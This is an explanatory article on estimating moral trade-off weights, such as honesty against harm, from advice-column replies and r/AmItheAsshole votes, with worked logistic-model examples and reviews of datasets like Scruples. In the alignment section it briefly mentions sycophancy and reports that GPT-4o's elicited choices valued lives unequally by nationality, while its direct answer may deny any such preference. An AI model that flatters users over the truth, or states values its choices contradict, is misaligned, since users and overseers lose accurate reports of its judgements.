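# Learning moral trade-off weights from advice-column judgements

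## The basic model of moral dimensions, weights and verdicts

Advice columns and online forums hold a large record of everyday moral judgements. On r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and commenters vote on who was at fault. Many cases in columns and forums set one consideration against another, such as honesty against kindness, and columnists and commenters rarely state how much each one counted. Researchers try to infer this from the judgements. They describe each case by a few numbers and look for the weights on those numbers that best predict what the judges decided.

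An invented letter shows what such a weight is:

> My sister spent six years writing a novel and asked me what I thought of it. I found it dull from start to finish. I told her I loved it. Was I wrong?

A letter writer who saw no way to be both honest and kind lied to a sister to avoid hurting her. A columnist who answers "you should have told her" treats the deceit as worse than the hurt it avoided, while one who answers "let it go" treats the hurt as worse. The weight of dishonesty is a number for how far a given amount of deceit pushes the answer towards blame, and hurt has its own weight. A single answer shows only which harm the columnist judged worse in that case. With thousands of answers to letters that mix deceit and hurt in different proportions, we can begin to estimate how large the two weights are relative to each other.

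Benjamin Franklin described an early version of this idea in a 1772 letter of advice. He weighed the reasons for and against a decision and crossed out those that balanced. If two reasons against seemed equal to three in favour, he struck out all five, which makes each reason against worth, on average, one and a half reasons in favour. He called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra" and admitted that the weights lack the precision of real algebra.

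### From scores to a probability

A moral dimension is one consideration that can count for or against an act, such as dishonesty, harm or a broken obligation. A dimension score says how strongly that dimension is present in a described case. In the example below, 0 means absent, 1 means plainly present, and larger numbers mean graver instances. A verdict is a judge's recorded answer about the case, usually "at fault" or "not at fault". The model connects the scores to the verdict in two steps:

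z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

P(at fault) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is the score on one dimension, and each w is the weight on that dimension, or how much one unit of the score shifts the judgement. The baseline, b, is the judge's readiness to blame when every score is zero, and a negative b means the judge leans towards acquittal. The total, z, can be any number. The logistic function in the second line converts z to a value between 0 and 1. A z of 0 becomes 50%, large positive values approach 100%, and large negative values approach 0%.

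Take b = −1, a dishonesty weight of 1.5 and a harm weight of 1.0. Four cases then come out as follows.

| Case | Dishonesty | Harm | z | P(at fault) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lie nor harm | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Harm alone | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 50% |
| A lie alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Both together | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |

The lie in the letter belongs in the third row. If the writer had told the truth and hurt the sister, the case would belong in the second row, so judges with these weights are a little more likely to blame the writer for the lie than for the hurtful truth. If the sister gave up a job because of the praise, the lie would also have done harm, and the probability of blame would rise to 82%. The lie raises the probability of blame by 35 percentage points in a harmless case and 32 in a harmful one, although its weight is the same in both, because the logistic curve is steepest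 in the middle. One unit of dishonesty always multiplies the odds of blame by e^1.5, about 4.5, and one unit of harm always multiplies them by e, about 2.7.

The model produces a probability because judges disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. A figure of 62% could mean that 62 judges in 100 reliably condemn the lie, or that every judge condemns it 62% of the time. Pooling, which means fitting one set of weights to the judgements of many people or contexts, mixes these two kinds of variation.

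Somebody also has to supply the scores. In *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how language models revise their beliefs as evidence accumulates, the labeller decides whether each fact in a forum post, heard alone, would make a judge lean towards thinking the poster in the wrong, lean the other way, or do neither. These labels have a direction but no size, so they are cruder than the scores in the table. But judging each fact separately is useful for scoring too, because a rater who already thinks the letter-writer a bad person may score everything the writer did as more dishonest and more harmful. The scores would then contain the verdict they are supposed to explain.

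### Exchange rates

An exchange rate is the ratio of two weights, and it gives how much of one consideration offsets a unit of another. Here it is 1.5 divided by 1.0, or 1.5, so one unit of dishonesty weighs as much as 1.5 units of harm. An honest act with a harm score of 1.5 would be blamed 62% of the time, the same as the lie.

When there are only two values, a single number can represent the trade-off between them. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) defines a speaker's utility, the total the speaker tries to increase, as λ times helpfulness plus (1 − λ) times honesty. Only honesty counts at λ = 0, and only helpfulness counts at λ = 1. Weighting honesty 1.5 times as heavily as helpfulness corresponds to λ = 0.4.

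Any such number depends on the units of the scores. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two driving routes. A congested city route scores −1.8 on efficiency, which is negative travel time, and −2.0 on sustainability, which reflects fuel. A motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weights efficiency at 2 and sustainability at 1 gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway, even though it is worse on efficiency, which the driver considers more important. Measuring time in units a tenth as long changes the efficiency scores to −18 and −21. With the same weights, the totals become −38 for the city and −43.2 for the motorway, so the driver takes the city route.

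Moral weights depend on the scale used to score each dimension. If raters score harm from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, the harm weight drops from 1.0 to 0.1 and the ratio of the honesty weight to the harm weight rises from 1.5 to 15, but the predicted verdicts don't change. The claim that people care 1.5 times as much about honesty as about harm is therefore meaningless unless the units of both are specified.

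The overall size of the weights describes how consistently verdicts follow the priorities expressed by their ratio. Multiplying b and both weights by ten leaves the exchange rate at 1.5, but the lie alone now draws blame more than 99% of the time. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses a separate parameter, β, for consistency. At β = 0 a person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

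### Letting the weights depend on context

So far a lie has counted the same wherever it occurs, but the weights may depend on context, meaning features of the situation such as the relationship between the people. The notation w(c) stands for the weights in context c. Suppose that the dishonesty weight is 1.5 for a lie about a sister's novel and only 0.2 for a lie that conceals a surprise party. The party lie then draws blame 31% of the time. The result would also be 31% if the weight stayed at 1.5 and the party lie simply involved less dishonesty, with a score of about 0.13. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the verdict alone, so to show that a context changed a weight, they need scores that they fixed beforehand, on grounds independent of the verdict.

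Fitted trade-offs between honesty and kindness change when the speaker's purpose changes. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had fitted to human choices in 2020. Participants imagined telling someone what they thought of, say, a cake that person had baked, and chose a remark while trying to be informative, kind, or both. The model adds up weighted utilities for conveying the truth, pleasing the listener and appearing to strike a particular balance between truth and kindness, then turns the total into choice probabilities with an exponential rule, much as the verdict model does. On a scale where 1 is all information and 0 is all kindness, the fitted balance that speakers wished to project was 0.49 under the informative goal, 0.37 under the kind goal and 0.36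 under both. People with both goals tended towards indirect phrases, such as "not amazing" for a terrible cake. When Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same goals, the fitted weights shifted in a consistent direction and by more than they had in people. Because the experimenters told participants what to aim at, the result shows that fitted weights respond to a known change of purpose, but not whether people who judge letters change their weights unprompted.

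Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that weights should change with context. They weight whole ethical theories instead of single dimensions, and call these weights credences. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin, which many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict the blockade reliably, so Szabo and Modgil apply a factor of 0.1 to the utilitarian assessment of saving the insulin. They conclude that the rule of rescuing people in immediate danger should prevail even if most people prefer utilitarianism. Their argument rests on this constructed case, and they give no data on how people judge it.

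This raises the questions of whether a record of verdicts is enough to recover w, and whether w(c) is the same for every c. These questions are hard to answer separately. If half the letters in a collection involve lies that carry a weight of 1.5 and the other half involve lies that carry a weight of 0.2, a single weight fitted to all the letters will normally fall somewhere in between and describe neither half accurately.

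### Preference models and inverse reinforcement learning

A preference model is a statistical model that turns weighted scores into the probability of a verdict or a choice. The textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) covers both accept-or-reject answers, which have the form of a verdict, and comparisons between options. The best-known model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which the textbook's *Conclusion* places in a tradition running from Thurstone's work on perception in 1927 to McFadden's econometrics in 1974. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as giving each item a hidden strength r, so that the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is the logistic function of rᵢ − rⱼ. Suppose a judge must say which is worse, the kind lie or the cruel truth. The difference is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the judge picks the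 lie as worse 62% of the time. This matches the 62% in the table only by coincidence. The baseline b applies to both options and cancels, so comparisons cannot be used to estimate how ready a judge is to blame in general. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses this form for dilemmas about self-driving cars, taking a weighted sum of abstract features for each outcome and applying a logistic function to the difference.

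Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent values from its actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. In IRL, the researcher observes the behaviour, assumes that it serves the agent's aims well, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Usually many reward functions fit. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the task into learning what each value means in a given domain, which corresponds to the dimension scores, and learning how an agent combines the values, which corresponds to the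 weights. For advice columns, the action can be the columnist's verdict. A verdict is a single step with no later consequences to plan for, so IRL reduces to fitting the preference model above if the judge also chooses by a logistic rule, but the two methods differ when actions come in sequences.

Learners of this kind can work with noisy evidence, at least in simulation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents, each with its own weights on principles such as favouring kin or returning favours. A learner observed up to 2,000 of their decisions and judgements, and its estimates improved with more observations. But its estimates about agents outside its own group stayed uncertain, because most of its observations came from kin and group members. A column's selection of letters could similarly skew the evidence.

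### Two senses of "metric over values"

A "metric over values" may mean a set of exchange rates, which a judge can use to convert every consideration into a common unit and say which of two acts is worse. It may also mean a rule that takes the dimension scores of any two cases and returns how far apart they are morally. In the stricter usage, only the distance rule is a metric, and it is fixed if the same rule holds in every context.

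Two acts can be about equally bad and still have little in common. In the running example, the kind lie and the cruel truth differ by only 0.5 in total blame, but one is all deceit and the other all hurt. One natural distance adds up the weighted differences on each dimension, which puts the two cases 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 apart. The exchange rates don't determine which distance to use. Truong's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, describe models in which a person prefers whichever option is closest to an ideal point, and list as a drawback that the modeller has to choose a distance function. The usual choice is Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which puts the two cases about 1.8 apart with the same weights.

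### Why alignment researchers want the weights

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. A system that advises people or acts for them will face conflicts between those values, such as between honesty and kindness when a user asks for an opinion on a bad novel they wrote. Murthy and colleagues doubt that training towards single attributes such as "helpfulness" or "truthfulness" prepares a model for such trade-offs, and point to sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues consider numerical weights a natural way to resolve conflicts between principles while leaving room for ambiguous cases.

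Szabo and Modgil describe one way to base a system's behaviour on human judgements, which is to collect people's choices in simulated dilemmas, use some form of IRL to derive each person's reward function, and aggregate the results into a reward function for the machine. De Font-Reaulx notes that people never get to demonstrate most of what they value. For example, few have had occasion to show that they do not want a scorpion in the bedroom. A system therefore has to extrapolate, which De Font-Reaulx would do by reasoning from one value to another. Weights on general dimensions are another way to extrapolate, because they apply to letters that nobody has written yet. In their survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress that the human feedback behind current language models is noisy and subjective and often varies from person to person, which is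 a problem for any single set of weights. Even weights that fit the verdicts perfectly would only describe how people judge, so we would need a separate argument to settle whether a machine ought to judge as they do.

A system can weigh goods against each other at rates that nobody chose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models were asked to choose between pairs of outcomes. The experiment fitted a utility curve to the answers for each kind of good, then used the curves to calculate how much of one good equalled a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one Japanese life equalled roughly ten American lives. If the same model is asked directly, its answer may be that it does not prefer one country's people to another's.

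## Dear Abby and r/AmItheAsshole as records of moral judgement

To fit weights, researchers need many cases and a human verdict on each. In Dear Abby, an American newspaper advice column, one columnist at a time has chosen letters and replied to them for decades. On r/AmItheAsshole, hundreds of strangers may vote on a single story.

### One columnist's replies

Pauline Phillips started Dear Abby in 1956 under the pen name Abigail Van Buren, and her daughter Jeanne writes it today. At its height, more than 1,200 newspapers carried the column, according to *30 Years of American Anxieties*, The Pudding's data essay about the letters.

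Dear Abby's replies are free text, so researchers have to convert them into verdicts, and many contain no verdict. Kanervo, Jones and White compared Dear Abby columns from the early 1990s with 1940s columns by Dorothy Dix, the best-known columnist of the previous generation, in *One Hundred Years of Advice*. Dix mostly told people how to behave towards family and friends. Dear Abby did this too, but also printed readers' complaints and reminiscences, passed questions on to lawyers and doctors, and invited readers to dispute the advice. A researcher would have to discard much of this material before fitting trade-off weights.

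A language model can classify the columnist's replies. Blakeley (2026) collected 24,064 Dear Abby columns from 1964 to 2026 and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, read 100 from each decade. For each reply, the model chose who was mainly responsible for resolving the problem, from a list that included a woman, a man, outside support and society. The answers varied across the decades, but the share assigned to women in the 2020s did not differ significantly from the share in the 1960s. These answers don't show who was at fault, because a columnist may tell a wife to find a counsellor because her husband drinks without blaming her for the drinking. To get verdicts, a researcher would have to ask the model who the columnist thought was at fault.

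Weights fitted to a single columnist's replies aren't blurred by disagreement between judges, but even one judge's replies can look inconsistent. In one week of January 1949, Dorothy Dix told a reader to sacrifice her own happiness for her husband and children, and told another not to marry a man she didn't love in order to support her brother. Kanervo and colleagues reconcile the two replies by pointing to Dix's belief that marriage creates a duty to spouse and children that comes before duties to others. A single weight for self-sacrifice would miss this distinction, so a model would need either a separate dimension for marital duty or a weight that depends on who benefits. Pooling all of Dear Abby's replies would also mix the judgements of a mother and her daughter over about seventy years of changing norms.

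### Votes from strangers

Reagle (2025) recounts in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* that the photographer Marc Beaulac founded AITA in 2013 after an argument about the office air conditioning. The forum's rules forbid requests for advice and define commenters' main job as assigning blame. Posts must describe a non-violent conflict, and the moderators ban stories about romance, sex, health and revenge.

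Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole use one of five labels. INFO means the commenter needs more information. The other four are YTA ("you're the asshole"), NTA ("not the asshole"), ESH ("everyone sucks here") and NAH ("no assholes here"). Each of these four records two yes-or-no judgements, one on whether the poster is at fault and one on whether the other person in the story is.

| | Other person at fault | Other person not at fault |
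|---|---|---|
| Poster at fault | ESH | YTA |
| Poster not at fault | NTA | NAH |

Researchers who want a single verdict on the poster often merge ESH with YTA and NAH with NTA. This discards the commenter's judgement of the other person. If the sister in the novel example had bullied the letter writer into giving an opinion, some commenters might have voted NTA instead of NAH, but the merged data would not show the difference.

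Readers can also vote each comment up or down. After 18 hours, a bot takes the label from the highest-scoring comment and attaches it to the post as the community's verdict. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues describe this rule in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, as does WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*. The official verdict can therefore differ from the label most commenters chose. If 60 commenters write NTA and 40 write YTA, but a YTA comment has the highest score, the post is marked YTA. Researchers have to decide whether to use the official verdict or count the labels themselves.

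Whoever writes the top comment also earns a point towards a title shown beside their username. The titles range from "Partassipant" (1 point) to "Galasstic Overlord" (1,500 points). Commenters who want points have a reason to write what other readers will approve of, even if they don't agree with it themselves.

### What the records leave out

Both sources give only one person's account of a dispute. AITA's instructions, which The New Daily (2024) quotes, ask posters to "give us both sides of the story", but the same person writes both sides. The sister might say that she had begged for frank criticism before sending the novel to a publisher. This is a serious problem for working out who was at fault. It matters less for estimating weights, because the judges and the raters who score the case read the same slanted text. But it does distort the weights if judges suspect a poster is hiding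 something and the raters believe the story.

The options the writer never considered are also missing. A commenter who votes YTA on the lie about the novel may think the blunt truth would have been even worse, and that the writer should have praised the dialogue and mentioned the slow chapters. The vote therefore doesn't mean the commenter gives honesty more weight than kindness.

The unprinted letters can bias the fitted weights directly. The Pudding notes that columnists publish only a fraction of the letters they receive. Suppose a columnist has the weights from the earlier example, and so condemns 62% of harmless lies, but prints only half of the rebukes to liars and all of the replies that excuse a lie. Printed replies then condemn just 45% of harmless lies. If the columnist prints letters about honest acts regardless of the reply, a model fitted to the column gives dishonesty a weight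 of about 0.8 instead of 1.5. Dropping half of all rebukes, regardless of subject, would change only the baseline.

The two sources also draw on different people. Phillips reported that about 70% of respondents to a 1980s reader survey on infidelity were women, and The Pudding guesses from this that about two-thirds of letter writers were women too. Reagle reports that roughly 64% of Reddit users are men, and quotes a user who says AITA has a reputation for attracting teenagers and people in their early twenties. If weights fitted to the two sources differed, the cause could be the judges, the cases or the way each source produces a verdict.

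### Letters and titles without verdicts

The best-known Dear Abby dataset cannot be used on its own to estimate weights, because it contains the letters but not the replies. The Pudding gathered more than 20,000 letters printed between the mid-1980s and 2017, sorted those about sex, religion and LGBTQ issues by keyword, and grouped others by the person the writer was worried about. The data can show which conflicts people wrote about and how this changed. For example, letters about pornography became more common as the internet spread. To estimate weights, someone would have to find the columns through the web addresses in the entries and match each letter to its answer.

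*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) used even less of the column. It combined 12,000 titles from the Dear Abby archive with 30,000 AITA titles, 32,000 titles from a Reddit forum for confessions, and 30,000 sentences from a collection of short stories. Crowd workers read each one and wrote one to five rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", producing 292,000 in all. Workers then labelled the rules and the actions in them on 12 attributes, including how good or bad the action is, how many people would agree, whether it is legal, and which broad moral concerns it involves. None of this used the columnist's opinion, so the Dear Abby part of the dataset records what crowd workers thought about the titles.

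The rules for a single situation can conflict. For "punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list rules against injuring people, stealing and betraying a friend, and a fourth that allows the wish for revenge. The rules identify relevant considerations, and the labels rate each action separately rather than the whole story, so they could be a starting point for dimension scores that don't depend on the verdict. But a title gives little idea of how badly the friend was hurt or how much was stolen, and the dataset has no judgement on whether the theft excuses the punch.

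### Stories with vote counts

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) matched full stories with verdicts. The researchers took 32,766 r/AmItheAsshole posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and extracted 626,714 labels from the comments, with a median of eight labels per story. In one story, a man closes the door on a salesperson who hasn't yet spoken, and all seven commenters side with him. The researchers counted only comments that replied directly to the post, because replies to other comments are less likely to be independent judgements. Posters sometimes edit their stories after reading the comments, so the researchers used the original text saved by a bot and dropped posts for which they couldn't find it.

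In a sample of the data, 54.4% of labels were NTA, 29.8% YTA, 8.9% NAH, 4.8% ESH and 2.1% INFO. The data include the count for each label, so a researcher can tell which stories split the forum. Lourie and colleagues also used the counts to predict a range of possible vote shares for each story, rather than a single probability. A 50% output from an ordinary classifier could mean that the crowd would split evenly, or that it would be unanimous but the direction is uncertain. Predicting a range distinguishes these two cases.

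The language models of 2020 had difficulty predicting the verdicts from the stories. The best model scored about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the five labels. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that knew the exact share of the community behind each label would score only 0.71, because commenters disagree. The same limit would apply to a model with the right trade-off weights.

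Lourie and colleagues also built 10,000 comparisons. They shortened the posts' titles to bare actions, paired these at random, and asked five crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. These comparisons have the form that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Workers judged actions with the main verb "lying" worse in 132 of 180 appearances, and those with "ruining" in 92 of 110. These rates can't be read as weights, because an act that ruins something may also be cruel or dishonest, and random pairing doesn't hold those other features constant.

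Nguyen and colleagues sorted AITA posts into topics that could serve as contexts for separate weights. They downloaded posts from June 2013 to April 2020, removed short and little-discussed ones, and kept about 108,000, using the official verdict for each. An algorithm grouped the 102,998 posts from before 2020 into 70 clusters based on similar wording. The researchers then named and merged the clusters by hand, which left 47 topics, such as family, money and manners, that cover 94% of the posts. To check the result, they showed 285 crowd workers posts with the algorithm's four most likely topics for each. On posts the algorithm had not been trained on, workers picked 1.75 topics on average, and 82% of answers included at least one of the algorithm's top two. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe each post by a pair of topics. Only 396 of the 1,081 possible pairs have at least 50 posts,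 so most pairs have too little data for separate weights.

The pairs give a first hint that the same consideration may count differently in different settings. Words related to independence correlate with blame in posts about time and work, but with acquittal in posts about communication and money. Because the correlations are only between word counts and verdicts, the difference could come from the scores rather than the weights, as with the lie about the surprise party.

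Nguyen and colleagues also looked for words linked to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Posts about family and religion often used both loyalty and sanctity words, while the top comments used mainly sanctity words. A researcher who scored those cases from the poster's wording alone could give loyalty more prominence than the commenters did. Later work has used more of the forum. Yudkin and colleagues analysed 369,161 posts, and researchers have used the Moral Dilemma Dataset to study the reasons commenters give.

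### How other people's votes change a judgement

All the AITA datasets have the problem that commenters can read what others have written before they vote. In September 2026, Chen, Shin and colleagues published *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, a randomised experiment on how much such information matters. They chose 135 dilemmas with at least 50 verdicts each from the posts Nguyen and colleagues had collected, and deliberately included many that had divided the forum. They counted 54,827 verdicts on these posts, merging the labels into "at fault" and "not at fault". A language model rated how certain each commenter sounded.

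The 2,159 participants, recruited online, each judged two dilemmas, for a total of 4,318 judgements. For each dilemma, they gave a verdict and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They then saw one of four screens, depending on their randomly assigned group, and answered again. None of the screens showed any arguments. The first group saw what share of forum users agreed and disagreed with their verdict, the second saw how many users on each side sounded certain, and the third saw both. The control group saw nothing about other people and picked a topic for the dilemma instead.

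Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the person changed the verdict or became less confident in it, and as strengthened if the person kept the verdict and became more confident.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How divided others were | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

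The second column covers only the 1,924 judgements that began below full confidence, since the others could not get stronger. All three displays raised the rates of both weakening and strengthening. Seeing how divided others were tripled the rate of weakening, but some of those participants kept their verdict and only lost confidence, so fewer than 15.9% may have changed sides.

The effect depended on which side the participant was on. Among participants who saw only how opinion was divided, 27.3% of judgements weakened when the participant was in the minority, compared with 7.9% when in the majority. In the fitted model, a rise in disagreement from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds of weakening by about 2.5. Among participants who saw only certainty, 18.5% of judgements weakened when their own side sounded less certain than the other, compared with 5.3% when it sounded at least as certain.

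When participants saw both kinds of information, certainty on their own side was still associated with less weakening, but certainty on the opposing side had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority with good reasons keep its position, but could equally protect a mistaken minority from correction. Some participants rejected the information outright, including one who wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions."

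Participants were randomly assigned a screen, so the differences between the four groups are good evidence that the information caused the changes. The comparisons between majority and minority are weaker evidence because participants' own first verdicts determined which side they were on. Chen and colleagues had planned a statistical model that accounted for similarities between judgements by the same person or about the same dilemma. They switched to a simpler model because it predicted new data better, but it may overstate the precision of the estimates for disagreement and certainty.

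The experiment doesn't measure the effect on the forum itself. AITA commenters see arguments and rankings as well as opinions, and many read them before reaching their own verdict. Some may change their minds for good reasons, such as a missed detail in the story. But if percentages alone can sway people who have already committed to a verdict, a page of confident comments probably affects people who haven't. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of upvotes, partly because upvotes tend to favour the majority or official verdict. Restricting the data to direct replies, as Lourie and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem, because people can still read the other comments before replying.

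Votes cast in sight of other votes are therefore not independent readings of each person's weights. A small change to the basic model shows what can go wrong:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + s(2m − 1)

Here m is the share of earlier voters who blamed the poster, and s is the strength of their influence. An even split adds nothing to z. With the earlier weights of 1.5 for dishonesty and 1.0 for harm, first voters who judge alone blame the poster 62% of the time for a harmless lie and 27% of the time when there is neither a lie nor harm. If later voters see those shares and s is 2, they blame the poster 73% and 13% of the time. A researcher who fits the original model to the later votes gets weights of about 2.9 and 1.9. The exchange rate is still about 1.5, but the judges look much more consistent than they are. If influence is stronger in busy threads, and busy threads tend to be about weddings, the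 weights will also seem to change for weddings even if people's values stay the same.

Influence also reduces how much information each vote adds. The 135 dilemmas have about 406 forum verdicts each. If influence produces a correlation of just 0.05 between any two votes on the same post, 406 votes give about as precise an estimate of the community's view as 19 independent votes would. Collecting more posts therefore helps more than collecting more votes per post.

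The experiment produced a small set of verdicts without this problem. Participants gave their first answers before they saw anything about other people, so each dilemma has about 32 independent verdicts. The verdicts cover only 135 dilemmas, so they could support estimates for a few dimensions at most.

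## Condemnation rates in 369,161 forum posts

A simple way to look for moral weights in the forum's votes is to sort posts by the kind of act they describe and measure how often commenters blame the poster for each kind. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 369,161 AITA posts and about 11 million comments from April 2018 to July 2021. Commenters condemned lying and cheating more often than deliberate harm. But condemnation rates can rank two considerations in the opposite order from their moral weights, so this result doesn't establish that dishonesty weighs more than harm.

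### Building the list of 29 types

Earlier studies of moral language in everyday life had mostly used the five or six concerns of moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Yudkin and colleagues wanted to draw their categories from the posts instead. Three of them read about 400 random posts and listed the dilemmas that recurred, then tested and extended the list on another 100. The final list had 29 types, each describing something one person may have done wrong. 79 students then checked the list by applying it to a sample of posts. They could tick as many types as they liked, and they chose "other" only 0.04% of the time.

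The list separates acts that a broader heading would merge. Harm, for example, can be intentional, unintended, risked or allowed. Honesty covers seven types, including telling a lie ("misrepresentation"), withholding information ("concealment") and hurting someone with the truth ("revelation"). In the example of the sister's novel, false praise would be misrepresentation and the blunt truth revelation. Both fall under honesty, so the average for that theme doesn't measure how people judge dishonesty.

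### Labelling the posts

Yudkin and colleagues then recruited 1,227 people online to label 5,090 posts, drawn in equal numbers from those the forum had excused, condemned and split over. Each rater read six to ten posts, picked the types that applied, and scored from 1 to 5 how well each one described the post. Raters picked 2.76 types per post on average, and nearly every post had at least three raters. On 88% of posts, at least two raters agreed on at least one type. This is a weak test of agreement, since three people who each picked three of the 29 types at random would pass it about two-thirds of the time.

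The researchers calculated a "fit score" for each type, equal to its share of all the points raters gave the post. In their example, one rater gives privacy violation 4 points and secret violation 5, another gives relational omission 2, and a third gives privacy violation 5. The total is 16, so privacy violation scores 9/16, or 0.56, secret violation 0.31 and relational omission 0.13.

Fit scores measure how prominent a type is in the post, not how serious the act was. A post only about a white lie and a post only about a forged will could both score 1 for misrepresentation. Each post's scores add up to 1, so if the second post also described the forger insulting a cousin, its misrepresentation score would fall, even though the forgery would be just as bad.

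To label the remaining 364,071 posts, Yudkin and colleagues trained four language models to predict fit scores from the text and tested them on posts held back from training. The best model was RoBERTa. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human scores, nearly as high as the 0.58 for a single human rater. The researchers then counted a type as present in a post if its predicted score was above a cut-off chosen for that type. This process misclassified some posts. If these errors are unrelated to the verdicts, they move the condemnation rates towards the overall average, so the true differences between types are larger than the measured ones.

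### How often commenters condemned each type

For each post, Yudkin and colleagues calculated the share of verdicts that blamed the poster (YTA or ESH), weighting each comment by its upvotes. If one NTA comment has 90 upvotes and two YTA comments have 5 each, the share is 10%, even though two of the three commenters blamed the poster. Counting every comment equally gave similar results overall (correlation 0.96). The condemnation rate of a type is the average share over all the posts that contain it. The researchers used only the 89% of posts in which, according to their model, the poster had committed the act.

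| Type | What the poster may have done | Condemnation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Cheated in a cooperative or trusting situation | 45.3% |
| Misrepresentation | Been deliberately dishonest | 43.2% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgement on someone | 42.7% |
| Intentional harm | Harmed or offended someone on purpose | 39.2% |
| Behavioural overreaction | Reacted too strongly to someone | 38.0% |
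| Concealment | Hidden information | 35.1% |
| Unintended harm | Harmed or offended someone by accident | 34.7% |
| Relational transgression | Done something the other person disapproves of | 32.7% |
| Private emotion | Had an inappropriate feeling that others don't know about | 28.1% |
| Relational omission | Not done what the other person wants or expects | 23.6% |

The average condemnation rate over all posts was 31%. Some of the differences in this rate match earlier findings from psychology experiments. For example, people blame intentional harm more than accidental harm, and lying more than staying silent. This suggests that the labels capture real differences between the posts.

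With so many posts, even small differences are statistically clear. The four-point gap between misrepresentation and intentional harm is only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the forum excused many lies and condemned many deliberate harms.

The wording of the types may explain some of the other gaps. A rater who labels something an overreaction has already partly judged the poster to be wrong. The relational omission label requires only that someone else wanted the poster to act, which can be true even if the poster was entirely in the right.

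To test whether the pattern holds outside Reddit, Yudkin and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans to describe an experience that had made them worry about being "in the wrong". They kept 510 answers, which 144 other people labelled and judged. Across the 29 types, frequency in this sample correlated at 0.73 with frequency on AITA, and judgements of wrongness correlated at 0.68 with the forum's condemnation rates. The forum and the wider population therefore tend to condemn the same types most, although the second correlation leaves more than half of the variation between types unexplained.

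### Why a rate is not a weight

A weight isolates one dimension, while a condemnation rate averages over posts that differ in many other ways. Most posts contain several types, so the rate for lying also reflects whatever tends to accompany lies.

Suppose judges care more about harm than dishonesty, with weights of 1.5 and 1.0 and a baseline of −1. They blame 62% of posters who do harm without lying, 50% of those who lie without doing harm, and 82% of those who do both. If a forum has 700 posts about harm alone, 100 about a lie alone and 300 about both, the condemnation rate is 68% for posts with harm and 74% for posts with a lie. Lying looks worse because three-quarters of the posts with a lie also involve harm, while only 30% of the posts with harm also involve a lie.

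Researchers can address this problem by fitting all the types in one model, so that each weight measures the effect of one type while the others stay fixed. But they would still need to know how serious each act was. If most deliberate harms on the forum are snide remarks and most lies are about large sums of money, commenters could condemn lies more often even if a unit of harm weighs more than a unit of dishonesty. Yudkin and colleagues think the worst harms are probably missing from their data, and say they can't tell whether honesty dilemmas would still draw more blame after controlling for severity or certainty.

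Severity can be measured. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 7, the stakes of the 135 dilemmas in their experiment on social influence. They told it to ignore who was at fault and didn't show it any votes. Handing a sister's child over to protective services scored 7, and giving a globe to a friend who believes the Earth is flat scored 1. The median score was 4. When human annotators compared pairs of posts, the model agreed with their majority almost as well as the individual annotators did.

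These ratings would need refining before anyone could use them as harm scores, because they cover everything at stake in the situation, including harm that the poster was trying to prevent. The danger to the sister's child raises the severity rating, but it may be the reason that calling protective services was right. Chen and colleagues also used the ratings to test whether people revise their judgements more readily when the stakes are high, and found no consistent relationship.

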